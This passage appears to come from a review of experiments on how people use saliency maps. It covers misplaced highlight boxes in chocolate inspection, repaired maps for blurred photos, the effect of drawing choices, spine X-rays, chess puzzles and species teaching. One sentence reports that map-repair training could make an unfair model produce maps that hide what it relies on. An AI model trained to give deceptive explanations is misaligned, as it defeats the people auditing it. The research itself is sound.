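Location matters far more in the task from *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023). Participants had five seconds to decide whether a mould of 81 chocolate bars contained a small fault. Before each picture, they saw the AI's verdict, "faulty" or "okay". In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty".

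The researchers simulated the AI, writing its verdicts and placing its highlight boxes themselves so that they could control how often each kind of mistake occurred. Their results therefore show how people react to a misplaced highlight, but not how often a real attribution method produces one.

They ran two experiments with 30 people each. The second used only fractures, the hardest faults to see, and produced these error rates:

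| | Share of trials | Verdict only | Verdict and box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, box in the right place | 46.7% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Fault, box in the wrong place | 10% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Fault that the AI missed, no box | 10% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| No fault, AI says "okay", no box | 23.3% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| No fault, AI says "faulty", box on an intact bar | 10% | 9.5% | 6.7% |

Only the differences in the first two rows were significant. Eye tracking showed that misplaced boxes led people to spend less time searching the rest of the mould (1.6 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds when they had only the verdict) and to look at the fault in fewer trials (53.6% instead of 74.9%).

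When the box was misplaced, the AI's verdict was still correct, but people checked the box, found intact chocolate and concluded that the AI was wrong. They relied too much on the explanation and therefore too little on the verdict. This was not overreliance in the usual sense, because accepting the verdict without looking would have led to no errors in those trials. When the AI raised a false alarm, judging by the box helped people answer a second faster, and they were no less accurate.

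Müller and colleagues suggest that participants may not have realised that a correct verdict can come with a wrong explanation, or may have found it too much work to search the other bars. The researchers also point out that errors were about as common with a misplaced box as when the AI missed the fault entirely. Misplaced boxes look especially harmful because they are compared with trials in which the verdict alone had already alerted people to a fault.

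Even with some boxes misplaced, people made fewer errors overall with boxes (12.5%) than without them (24.3%). But this difference depends on correct boxes being common in these trials. If the five situations are weighted equally, the error rates are 23.2% with boxes and 23.5% without, and the benefit nearly disappears.

For moulds that the AI rightly called faulty, one can work out how many misplaced boxes it would take to cancel the benefit. A correct box reduced errors by 30.8 points and a misplaced one added 24.8, so the break-even share of misplaced boxes is:

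30.8 ÷ (30.8 + 24.8) ≈ 55%

In the experiment, the share was about 18%. The calculation assumes that people would keep treating the boxes the same way, but they would probably start to ignore boxes that were wrong half the time.

### Repairing the maps of blurred photographs

Maps can also go wrong because the image is poor. In an example from Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2020), in *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, blurring a photograph of a man with a fish moved the Grad-CAM highlight from the fish to the man. To repair such maps, they trained a new network on blurred photographs with two goals, to classify the photograph correctly and to produce nearly the same map as an ordinary network produces for the sharp version:

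total loss = classification loss + ω × map loss

The map loss is the average squared difference between the two maps, and ω sets how much it counts.

In a study with 155 people, each participant saw seven photographs, each with a label and a map. The photographs were sharp, weakly blurred or strongly blurred. The map was distorted, repaired or taken from the sharp photograph. Participants then rated how likely each of ten possible labels was.

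The type of map made no difference with sharp photographs, where people chose the right label 99.0% of the time, or with strongly blurred ones, where they did so 79.9% of the time. But with weak blur, the error rate was 18.2% with distorted maps and 9.5% with repaired ones. The size of this improvement is uncertain, with a rough 95% interval from 0 to 18 points. One participant recognised a weakly blurred church only because the map highlighted its steeple.

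Every participant had a map, so the study cannot show whether a distorted map is worse than none. People also saw the label, and a convincing map may have made them more willing to believe it, which could explain some of the improvement. With strong blur, people rated the repaired maps as more helpful than the distorted ones (0.60 against −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3) but were no more accurate when using them.

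Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the distorted maps were faithful, since they reflected what the ordinary network used in the blurred photograph. The repair replaced that network with one whose maps better matched what people expect. The researchers warn that someone could misuse the technique to make an unfair model look fair, by training it to produce maps that hide what it relies on.

### When the position of a highlight matters

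All three studies fit the idea that the position of a highlight matters when people use it to do the task, and hardly matters when they can ignore it. Someone searching 81 chocolate bars in five seconds gains a lot from knowing where to look, but someone guessing an age can ignore the highlight because they can see the whole face and start from the AI's number.

Comparing the chocolate study with the age study provides only weak evidence on its own, because the chocolate study used crisp boxes and the age study used fine-grained maps, which may have been easier to ignore regardless of the task.

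Comparisons within a study are more convincing. In the blur study, the quality of the map made a difference only when people needed a hint and could still make use of one. In the chocolate study, both effects were larger in the second experiment, where the faults were harder to see. The benefit of a correct box rose from 14.3 to 30.8 points, and the cost of a misplaced one from 10.2 to 24.8. (The researchers also changed the lighting and the number of trials, so the harder faults may not account for the whole increase.)

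The 2019 experiment by Ray and colleagues, which Müller summarises, seems to contradict the age study. People worked with an AI that answers questions about pictures, and their performance improved with maps they rated highly and worsened with maps they rated poorly. But the maps were grouped by rating, not at random, so an easy picture might have led to both a better rating and better performance, even if the map contributed nothing.

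The choice of images can also make it harder to notice differences in map quality. Leemann, Rong and colleagues (2023), in *Caution to the Exemplars*, showed 320 people explanations of varying quality for images and for data in tables. Some examples were clear, while others were so ambiguous that human raters disagreed about the right label. Clear examples increased people's trust in plausible explanations and helped them spot highly implausible ones. An auditor who looks at ambiguous images may therefore miss a bad map. However, that result concerns trust, and according to Müller, map quality had little effect on performance in this study, perhaps because the ambiguity of the images mattered more.

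### Maps that make people agree

A good-looking map can make even a wrong AI answer more convincing. This may have happened in the studies where people copied a model's errors from partly masked faces or overdiagnosed healthy eyes.

Maehigashi, Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Modeling Reliance on XAI Indicating Its Purpose and Attention*, tried to isolate the effect by comparing Grad-CAM maps that people found easy or hard to interpret. Participants judged whether a body shape was obese or, in a harder task, whether a face looked drowsy. In the drowsiness task, showing maps lowered trust in the AI, but trust was higher when the maps were easier to interpret. Müller reports that in 2023 work by the same team, well-placed maps led people to agree with the AI whether or not it was right.

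The evidence from the drowsiness and obesity tasks is thin. The experiment split 209 participants across 24 combinations of conditions, or about nine people each. The statistical analysis also counted each person's five blocks of trials as separate cases. The easy and hard maps came from different networks, so the AI's answers could differ along with the maps, although the analysis took the AI's accuracy into account.

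Saliency maps can reduce people's agreement with an AI as well as increase it. Müller describes a 2023 study by Cau and colleagues in which maps increased agreement when the AI's confidence was low but reduced it when confidence was high. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021), people predicted a classifier's answers, and maps made their predictions more accurate when the classifier was wrong but less accurate when it was right. The proposed explanation is that maps remind people that an AI can fail on images they themselves find easy. The loss in accuracy was smaller than the gain, which suggests that the maps did more than make people doubt the classifier.

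Recent work has not settled how persuasive maps are. Ud Din and colleagues conclude from their review of research on clinicians that attribution maps often improve opinions of an AI, but that their effect on decisions and on uncritical reliance on the AI is less clear. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues note in *Imperfections of XAI* that researchers have studied wrong advice from an AI but largely neglected wrong explanations. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025) does vary whether explanations are correct, testing whether people debugging a model are affected by seeing the correct or the wrong ones first. The order had a small effect on agreement with the model within a session and none from one session to the next.

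### How agreement alone changes accuracy

Suppose that people can only accept or reject an AI's answer, and that a map makes them accept 10 percentage points more answers, right and wrong alike. The map has not helped anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one, but accuracy can still change. If p is the share of AI answers that are right, people gain 10 points on that share and lose 10 points on the rest:

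change in accuracy = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

| Share of right AI answers | Gain from right answers | Loss from wrong answers | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3.3 | 6.7 | −3.3 points |
| 1/2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 2 | +6 points |

A map that makes people agree with the AI more often would look harmful in an experiment where most of the AI's answers are wrong, as in the one by Nguyen and colleagues, and helpful where most are right. If a map makes people more sceptical instead, these effects reverse, and a 10-point drop in agreement lowers accuracy by 6 points when the AI is right 80% of the time.

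The formula requires that agreement has room to rise equally for both kinds of answer. Someone who already accepts 98% of the right answers can gain at most 2 points there. If that person also accepts 10 points more of the wrong answers, the change at p = 0.8 is:

0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4 points

A persuasive map is riskier for people who are already good at the task, because most of the additional answers it leads them to accept will be wrong.

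### Separating persuasion from better judgement

If a study reports separate acceptance rates for right answers (R) and wrong ones (W), anyone can calculate the accuracy for an AI that is right more or less often:

accuracy = p × R + (1 − p) × (1 − W)

The difference R − W shows how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, and it does not change if a map raises both rates by the same amount. But persuasion rarely has such an even effect, since a rate of 95% has less room to rise than a rate of 50%. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate the ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to say yes, provides a better measure:

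d′ = z(R) − z(W)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. Suppose people accept 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0.84. A map that only makes them more willing to agree might raise both positions by 0.3, which brings the acceptance rates to about 87% and 62%. R − W then falls from 30 to about 25 points, as if people had become worse at judging the answers, but d′ is still 0.84.

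For the unaltered dog photographs in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, people who saw only the confidence score accepted 75.1% of the right labels and 58.3% of the wrong ones, for a d′ of 0.47. People who saw Extremal Perturbation maps accepted 79.0% and 67.5%, for a d′ of 0.35. The maps seem to have made people more likely to accept labels and slightly worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. These d′ values are rough estimates because they use group averages. A proper analysis would calculate d′ for each person, which requires enough right and wrong AI answers per participant.

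The mix of trials still matters when researchers use d′. People who notice that an AI is often wrong may examine its answers more carefully, so the AI's reliability during the experiment can affect how often they accept both correct and incorrect answers. Researchers who want to know how a map will work in practice still need to test it with a realistic share of errors.

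## How the same scores can be drawn differently

An attribution method produces scores, and someone has to decide how to turn them into a picture. The same scores can appear as a soft glow over half a photograph or as a few bright specks on black. If people do badly with the map, the cause may be the method or only the way the scores were drawn, and experiments that compare methods rarely separate the two.

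### The steps from scores to picture

The order of the steps varies, and most maps skip some of them.

| Step | Common choices |
|---|---|
| Combine the colour channels | Add the three scores, average them, or keep the largest absolute value |
| Treat the sign | Give positive and negative scores different colours, drop the negative ones, or ignore the sign |
| Clip extremes | Lower every score above a limit, such as the 99th percentile, to that limit |
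| Scale | Linear or logarithmic |
| Smooth | Blur the scores, fill small holes, remove stray specks |
| Apply a threshold | Hide scores below a certain value, or keep a fixed share of the pixels |
| Choose colours | Rainbow, red to blue, dark to bright |
| Combine with the image | Transparent overlay, side by side, outline, mask, or blur over the unimportant parts |

The first step, combining a pixel's colour scores into one value, can determine whether the pixel is visible on the map. Suppose a pixel scores +3 for red, −3 for green and 0 for blue. The sum and the average are both 0, so either would leave the pixel dark, but the largest absolute value is 3, which would make it visible.

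Whether to keep the sign of the gradient depends on the images. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a ball can get negative gradients if it is dark on a bright background and positive ones if it is white on a dark background. For ImageNet photographs, they got clearer pictures by ignoring the sign. For handwritten digits, the sign is worth keeping, because the digits in their data are always white and a positive gradient therefore indicates support for the class.

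Each map is usually scaled to its own maximum, so its highest score gets the strongest colour even if all its scores are tiny. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 therefore produce the same picture as scores of 100, 200 and 300.

Some researchers multiply the map by the image. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced Integrated Gradients, added up the scores across the colour channels and used the result to scale the brightness of the photograph's pixels. As with gradient times input, some of the detail then comes from the photograph. Yang and Kim pasted a dog into pictures of scenes and adjusted the dog until the network's output was almost the same with and without it. All the methods they tested except Grad-CAM and the plain gradient still gave that area much higher scores when the dog was there, in over 80% of the pictures. Yang and Kim therefore question multiplying by the image, although Guided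 Backpropagation, which does not do so, also highlighted the dog.

### Five scores, one of them very large

Suppose five pixels have the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, and a screen can show brightness from 0 (black) to 255.

| Score | Linear | Clipped at 4, then linear | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 64 | 38 |
| 2 | 5 | 128 | 61 |
| 3 | 8 | 191 | 77 |
| 4 | 10 | 255 | 89 |
| 100 | 255 | 255 | 255 |

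With linear scaling, the first four pixels are almost indistinguishable from black. Clipping scores at 4 makes them visible, but the pixels scoring 4 and 100 look identical. Logarithmic scaling, using log(1 + score), keeps all five in order, but the pixel scoring 100 looks less than three times as bright as the one scoring 4.

Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, found the same problem in real maps. With linear scaling, an Integrated Gradients map of a fireboat showed only the 500 or so strongest pixels, which held 7.7% of the total attribution. Across 63 images and three methods, it took around 150,000 of a map's roughly one million pixels to cover 80% of the total attribution.

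Pixels with a twenty-fifth of the highest score had to be visible to cover 75% of the attribution in the fireboat map. At that ratio, 4 to 100, linear scaling gave them a brightness of about 10. Clipping at the 99th percentile raised it to about 50, which people can see. The invented example differs only in that its single bright pixel holds 91% of the total, while most of the attribution in the fireboat map was in the pixels that linear scaling hid.

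A linear drawing can hide details that matter to a doctor. On a photograph of a retina with severe diabetic retinopathy, it left out many small haemorrhages that the clipped drawing marked. Two ophthalmologists preferred the clipped drawing, but their preference concerns only one image and doesn't show that clipping improves diagnosis.

Sundararajan and colleagues also suggest filling holes and removing specks to make maps easier to read. They warn that a model may rely on a texture that looks like noise, so tidying can remove part of the explanation.

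### Comparing methods or comparing drawings

Researchers usually draw Grad-CAM as a smooth coloured overlay and Integrated Gradients as scattered pixels. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) shows both methods on an image of a fireboat, with a mask for Integrated Gradients and a heatmap for Grad-CAM. The contrast comes partly from the difference in resolution and partly from habit. This difference in presentation may have contributed to Grad-CAM's lead over Integrated Gradients in the experiment with the black border.

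Maps drawn in the same colours can still use different scales. *Explainable AI Algorithms for Vibration Data-based Fault Detection* (2022) applies three methods to a network that looks for machine faults, and draws all the maps in one set of colours. It uses a linear scale for Grad-CAM and LIME, with the top 5% of scores clipped, and a logarithmic scale for Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, to reduce noise in the picture. If an engineer found one of these maps easier to use, it would be unclear whether the method or the scale was the reason.

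A factorial design separates the two by combining every method with every drawing and assigning people to the combinations at random. These accuracies are invented:

| | Coloured overlay | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 80% | 72% |
| Integrated Gradients | 74% | 66% |

The full table shows that the 14-point difference between Grad-CAM as an overlay (80%) and Integrated Gradients as a mask (66%) is due to both the method (6 points) and the drawing (8 points). The usual comparison would include only these two conditions, so the whole difference would look like an effect of the method.

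As with masked images, every map should mark the same area, say the top 10% of pixels. Researchers could also assign colours by rank, so that the top 1% of pixels is red in every map. This hides how much larger one score is than another, but each method gets the same amount of red.

If accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 points, about 31 people per combination of method and drawing give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect of either one. The groups can be this small because every participant counts towards both comparisons. Detecting a 10-point interaction, where the best drawing depends on the method, would take about 125 people per combination.

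One objection is that some pairings of method and drawing style are unnatural. Outlining thousands of scattered pixels would fill the image with tiny rings, and drawing Grad-CAM as fine dots would suggest more precision than its 49 scores have. A method could then do worse because it was drawn in a way that nobody would use for it.

The objection is fair if the aim is to choose between two finished tools. It then makes more sense to compare each method in its best drawing, provided the researchers put equal effort into both and choose the drawings with participants who are not in the final test. This comparison shows which combination of method and drawing works better, but not why. To find out why, researchers can use only drawings that suit both methods, or make the maps more alike before drawing them by applying both methods at the same layer, as *Towards Better Understanding Attribution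 Methods* (2022) does.

### Colour or blur

Only two of the 68 studies in Müller's review changed how the scores were drawn while keeping the attribution method the same. The larger one is *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, in which 631 people each looked at 150 photographs and predicted which of two labels a ResNet-50 would choose. Roughly a third saw no maps. Another third saw a transparent rainbow overlay, from blue for unimportant areas to red for important ones. For the rest, the photograph stayed sharp where the scores were high and was blurred where they were low.

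The researchers tried blur because the colours of an overlay mix with those of the photograph, and the unimportant regions stay visible and can distract people. Blur also resembles normal vision, which is sharp only at the centre.

How well people predicted the AI's answers did not differ significantly between the blur and colour drawings. When the AI was wrong, both drawings multiplied the odds of predicting its answer by about 1.5, compared with no explanation. When it was right, blur multiplied the odds by 0.61 and colour by 0.54. People without an explanation predicted 85% of the AI's correct answers, so these factors correspond to about 78% with blur and 75% with colour. The rough 95% interval for the difference between blur and colour is −1 to 5 percentage points.

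This is the best evidence that how the scores are drawn sometimes hardly matters, because the experiment was large and both groups saw the same scores. But it compared only two ways of drawing maps from a single method, and those maps were smooth. The method showed the network each image under 1,000 random masks and averaged the masks, giving more weight to those that led to the label. The result could be different for maps that highlight scattered pixels, since blurring the rest of the photograph would leave only tiny sharp dots in an unrecognisable image.

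### Fine maps and familiar colours in spine X-rays

In the smaller study, *Evidence-based XAI*, Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues (2024) found differences. They asked eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists to look for fractures in 18 X-rays, using a ResNeXt-50 network's advice and Grad-CAM maps. Nine of the X-rays came with a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer, and the other nine with a finer map from the layer before it.

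One group of physicians saw ordinary heatmaps that ran from red to blue. The other group saw maps that were entirely red if the AI had found a fracture and entirely blue if it had not, with stronger colour for higher scores. A physician in an earlier study had suggested this coding because an ordinary heatmap does not show the AI's answer at a glance.

The table shows differences in accuracy in percentage points. An asterisk marks those that Famiglini and colleagues report as significant.

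| | All | Up to 5 years' experience | More than 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine minus coarse map | 4.1* | 1.3 | 6.9* |
| Ordinary minus red/blue coding | 4.9* | 9.7* | 4.1 |

Fine maps seem to suit experienced physicians, and ordinary colours seem to matter more to less experienced ones. But the difference between the two groups is only 5.6 points in both rows, and Famiglini and colleagues report no test of it. They suggest that experts can use precise anatomical landmarks, while less experienced physicians do just as well with a broad hint.

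The maps in the first row also differ in their scores as well as their drawing, because they come from different layers. On an X-ray with a rare type of fracture, the fine map marked a telltale bend at the front of the vertebra, while the coarse map mainly marked a part at the back that this fracture does not affect. The comparison also used different X-rays for the fine and coarse maps. The physicians rated the two sets as about equally complex, but with nine X-rays in each, a few unusual cases could produce a difference of this size.

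In the second row, the scores were the same, but the physicians with ordinary heatmaps read the AI's answer in words, while the others had to infer it from the colour. Famiglini and colleagues attribute the ordinary heatmap's success to its familiarity, but the written answer could explain that success just as well.

The statistics make the results look more certain than they are. A difference of 4.1 points over nine X-rays is about a third of one diagnosis per physician. To calculate significance, Famiglini and colleagues enlarged the data from 16 physicians by resampling, which makes the intervals too narrow. Their 95% interval for the 4.1-point difference runs from 4.5 to 5.9, which does not contain the difference. For the colours, they report an adjusted p-value of 0.001, but an ordinary t-test based on their effect size, with eight physicians in each group, would give about 0.06. The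 overall advantage they report for ordinary colours should also lie between the advantages for fine maps (8.3 points) and coarse maps (5.6 points), but it is smaller than both.

Physicians' accuracy differed most between fine and coarse maps when the AI reported a fracture, and was 13.4 points higher with the fine maps. When the AI reported no fracture, their accuracy was 5.9 points lower with the fine maps, but this difference was not significant. A precise mark may help mainly when there is a fracture to point to.

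### Which drawings make a map seem to fit

Before people can use a saliency map, they have to judge what it marks. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) tested how the way a map is drawn affects this judgement. They drew Grad-CAM maps for a ResNet-50 as a heatmap, as five contour lines or as a mask that hid the parts of the image scoring below a threshold, and assigned 30 people to each.

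In each of 60 trials, participants saw a photograph with an outlined object and nine versions of the same map. The versions were all of the same type but had different settings, such as a higher or lower threshold. Participants selected every version that captured the object well. Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose imperfect maps. A third covered too much, a third covered too little and a third overlapped the object only partly.

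The type of drawing had no significant effect on its own, but it changed how much a better fit increased acceptance. When the overlap between map and object (intersection over union) rose by 0.1, people accepted about 0.85 more versions with contours, 0.80 more with heatmaps and 0.44 more with masks. In one example, a participant accepted six heatmaps of a polar bear, apparently by disregarding the weaker colours around it. Another accepted only three masks made from the same scores, probably because the mask cut the bear in two.

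People also accepted more versions when the map covered too much (3.59 of the nine on average) than when it covered too little (2.41). For maps that covered too much, the averages were 4.24 with contours, 3.90 with heatmaps and 2.63 with masks. This may favour Grad-CAM in ratings, because its large cells easily spill over the edges of a small object, and people seem to mind that less in a heatmap than in a mask.

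The best threshold also depended on the map. People preferred a higher threshold for maps that covered too much, since raising it shrinks the marked area. Applying one threshold to every method can therefore suit some methods better than others, as it can in automatic scoring.

The study measured plausibility and not performance, since participants had no task in which the map could help them.

### Displays in medicine and inspection since 2025

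No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared how well doctors or inspectors work with the same scores drawn as an overlay, a box and a contour. The study of chocolate moulds used only boxes, so it cannot show whether a heatmap in the same place would have helped as much.

Recent medical work has mostly collected opinions. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a paper about a group of muscle diseases, seven radiologists commented on five saliency maps. Some complained that the colour scale did not match what the image showed, or that the highlights were not specific enough. One disagreed with what the AI had highlighted. Better colours might help a radiologist who cannot read the scale, but not one who thinks the map marks the wrong place.

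*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a 2026 review of 14 studies, found that tests with the doctors who read the images were still uncommon. It calls for studies of whether explanations improve decisions or merely make the AI's output look more persuasive. Changing an explanation's colours or contrast could make the output look more persuasive without improving decisions.

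## When knowing where to look is enough

The attribution method mattered most when people saw only the highlighted region, and seemed to matter little when they judged photographs or scans they could see in full. The main explanation for this pattern is that a saliency map shows where a model found its evidence but not what it found there. Colin and colleagues proposed it to explain why maps failed in the fox task, and Müller applied it to the research as a whole. The argument has three premises:

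- A saliency map shows the location of the evidence, not its nature.
- In some tasks the location is enough to reach the answer, and in others people need to know more.
- A map improves performance only if it gives people information that they need and do not already have.

If so, switching methods or improving a method's map should help only when people need to know where something is and cannot tell without the map.

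Attribution methods compute a score for each place in the image, so their maps show which parts a model uses but not what it responds to in them. As Colin and colleagues point out, knowing that a model uses an animal's ears does not reveal whether it responds to pointed or round ones. But viewers can often work out the rest themselves. If a map marks the ground around a husky, they can see that the ground is covered in snow.

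Four earlier experiments show how tasks differ:

| Task | Can people tell where to look without a map? | Does the location settle the answer? | Did maps help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a model that relies on snow | No | Yes, snow is easy to recognise | Yes |
| Predict a model that tells similar leaves apart | No | Mostly, once people look at the veins or edge | Yes |
| Guess a person's age | Yes | No, people must turn wrinkles into a number | No clear effect |
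| Predict a model that confuses two foxes | Not necessarily | No, the marked parts look alike | No |

However, two methods could lead to different results even in a task where location is irrelevant, because one produces maps that make people more willing to agree with the AI.

The argument fits another pattern in Müller's review. In AI-focused tasks, maps mostly helped when the AI was wrong, while in image-focused tasks they helped only when it was right. A map that marks an irrelevant area can expose an AI's mistake, but it does not help someone find a fracture. In some studies, however, including the fox task, maps did not help people deal with an AI's mistakes. Müller suspects that the maps for right and wrong answers looked almost identical in those studies.

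### Cognitive fit theory

The idea that the presentation of information has to suit the task is older than saliency maps. In 1991, the information systems researcher Iris Vessey proposed cognitive fit theory to explain why graphs worked better than tables in some experiments and worse in others. Graphs suit people looking for a trend, while tables suit people who need an exact figure. When the presentation does not suit the task, people have to convert the information in their heads, which takes effort and can lead to mistakes.

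Haag uses this theory to interpret the finding that attribution, examples and counterfactuals did not differ significantly in how much they helped. A type of explanation can suit one task and not another, so an average over many tasks may hide real differences. This is plausible, but Haag did not measure how well the explanations fit the tasks. The meta-analysis also excluded studies in which people saw explanations only after each task, as a student might, although knowing where to look can matter a great deal in that setting.

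Cognitive fit theory differs slightly from the argument about location. A graph and a table can contain the same numbers, so someone given the less suitable one can still get the answer with more work. A map that shows only an ear's position doesn't contain its shape, so no amount of work will recover it. Drawing the same scores differently may help with poor fit, but missing information is a reason to add another kind of explanation.

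### Finding a move in chess

Among tasks with everything in view, the differences between methods were largest in a chess study. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gave 15 puzzles to 40 experienced players rated 1600 to 2000. Each puzzle came either without a map or with a map from one of three methods. The maps marked the pieces that mattered for a move chosen by the chess program Stockfish.

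All three methods remove one piece at a time and check how the program's evaluation of the position changes. A method by Greydanus and colleagues measures the change across all moves. One by Iyer and colleagues measures how much value the chosen move loses. SARFA, the method that Puri and colleagues developed, measures how much the chosen move loses compared with the other moves:

score = 2 × K × Δp ÷ (K + Δp)

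To calculate Δp, SARFA uses the softmax to turn the values of all moves into shares that add up to one, then measures how much the chosen move's share drops when a piece is removed. K is 1 if removing the piece leaves the other moves' shares unchanged relative to one another, and falls towards 0 the more they change.

Suppose three moves have the values 2, 1 and 0, and the program chooses the first. Removing the queen makes every move 9 points worse, while removing a knight affects only the chosen move:

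| Piece removed | New values | Loss for the chosen move | Δp | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | −7, −8, −9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Knight | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

SARFA marks the knight and gives the queen a score of zero. Losing the queen would reduce the value more than losing the knight, but it would be bad whatever the player does next, so it does not explain the choice of move.

These are the players' results:

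| | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 56.67% | 77.5 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.0 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 71.0 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.3 seconds |

Solving a puzzle depends on knowing which pieces are involved, so whether a map helps or hurts should depend on its quality. Puri and colleagues report that the Greydanus maps often confused players by marking pieces unrelated to the solution, while the Iyer maps marked few pieces. Müller likewise attributes the harm to maps that marked too much or too little.

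SARFA's maps also agreed best with the pieces that three stronger players marked as important in 100 puzzles. So in this task, the method that best matched human judgement was also the most useful. But when people judged a network's labels, greater overlap between the map and the object was barely associated with better performance.

The evidence is weaker than the large differences suggest. Puri and colleagues report no statistical tests, and they were testing their own method. Their text describes the Iyer maps as marginally better than no map, but in their figures the Iyer maps are 32 points worse, so one of the two must be wrong. If each condition had about 150 answers, the rough 95% interval for SARFA's 16-point benefit is 5 to 26 points. This treats all answers as independent, although each player solved several puzzles.

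Even SARFA leaves out some locations that matter. It works by removing pieces, so it cannot mark an empty square, even when a move depends on one.

### Learning to tell species apart

In most image-focused tasks, people have the saliency map while they decide, but in teaching, the map is useful if it shows learners where to look next time.

*Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to teach people to recognise visual categories, such as species of butterfly. Earlier methods showed a learner an image, asked for the category and then gave the right answer. The new method also highlights the parts of the image that identify the category, such as the black band on a viceroy butterfly or the white spots on a queen. On average, people taught this way did better on new images than people taught with existing methods.

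The highlights come from class activation mapping, a forerunner of Grad-CAM that weights a network's last feature maps by their connection to a class. Mac Aodha and colleagues always used the correct class, so learners never saw an explanation of a wrong answer, whereas a doctor using an AI might.

Their method also selects images whose maps should be easy to read. It estimates a map's difficulty from its values e(j), which run from 0 to 1 over J pixels:

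difficulty = −(1/J) × Σⱼ e(j) × log e(j)

A pixel with a value of 0 or 1 adds nothing to the sum, while a pixel at 0.5 adds about 0.35. A map with a few clearly marked regions is therefore easier by this measure than one with faint highlighting everywhere. The method also favours images typical of their category, so comparing the complete method with teaching by labels alone does not separate the benefit of the maps from that of the choice of images.

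Müller reports that people in a 2023 study by Wang and Vasconcelos learned more from real saliency maps than from randomly selected areas, so the benefit did not come merely from having something highlighted. Müller calls category learning the one type of image-focused task in which maps helped consistently, although only these two studies tested it.

Saliency maps suit teaching because the distinguishing features are hard for a beginner to find but easy to see once someone points them out. If learners take the final test without an AI, the result also cannot be due to persuasion, because they have no AI answer to accept. The evidence shows that telling learners where to look can help, but it does not show that one attribution method teaches better than another.

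### How alike the marked regions look

If maps fail when people cannot see what distinguishes the marked regions, maps should help less when those regions look more alike. Colin and colleagues tested this by cutting out the patches that each method marked most strongly in images of the two classes. They compared the patches with LPIPS, which uses a neural network's responses to approximate human judgements of similarity. The table shows 1 minus the LPIPS score, so higher values mean the patches look more alike. The last row is calculated from the published similarity and utility scores.

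| | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.241 | 0.312 | 0.380 |
| Occlusion | 0.282 | 0.277 | 0.410 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.285 | 0.286 | 0.384 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.292 | 0.411 | 0.388 |
| Plain gradient | 0.304 | 0.334 | 0.378 |
| Gradient times input | 0.309 | 0.440 | 0.378 |
| *Correlation with utility* | *−0.97* | *−0.62* | *−0.31* |

Across all 18 combinations of method and task, the correlation is −0.75. Differences between the tasks account for part of this, but the correlation is close to perfect within the huskies and wolves task alone.

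That correlation may have a simpler cause. Snow and grass look different, so a method that finds the background produces patches that differ between the classes. A noisier map may also pick out bits of fur, which look more alike across the classes. The similarity score would then measure how well each method found the cue, and only indirectly whether knowing the location is enough.

Colin and colleagues suggest that maps may stop being useful above a certain level of similarity, but their figures do not support a single cut-off. For the leaves, Integrated Gradients had a similarity of 0.411, higher than any score in the fox task, yet it significantly improved people's predictions.

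### Adding what the model found

If the missing information is what the model found, supplying it should help. Müller describes three ways of doing so:

- showing other images that contain the feature the model detected
- generating a picture of what the model perceived and merging it into the image
- listing concepts, such as "stripes", with a score for how strongly each is present

In the studies Müller reviewed, combining locations with such information always worked better than ordinary saliency maps. For instance, in the black-border experiment, adding example images to the maps raised accuracy well above Grad-CAM's.

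CRAFT, the concept-based method by Fel and colleagues, fits the argument less well. It should have been most useful for the foxes, where ordinary maps had failed, but it did not help there. It did best with huskies and wolves, where location had already been enough. Either CRAFT did not convey the right information about the foxes, or the lack of such information was not the main problem. Its success with huskies and wolves is also uncertain, because it scored much lower on them in the later experiment.

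Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested the reverse case by showing locations to people who already had concepts. Their model first predicted features that dermatologists use to assess skin images, such as "plaque" or "scale", then used only those predictions to decide whether the image showed a malignant disease. Users could change a feature's score with a slider and see whether the model's answer changed.

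Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten images as either melanoma or a harmless growth. All of them had the concepts and sliders, and half also had saliency maps. Accuracy was 81.7% with maps (49 of 60) and 75% without them (45 of 60). The one-tailed p-value was 0.09, and a two-tailed test, which also allows for maps doing harm, would give about 0.18. The approximate 95% interval for the benefit runs from −4 to 17 percentage points, so the study does not establish whether the maps helped.

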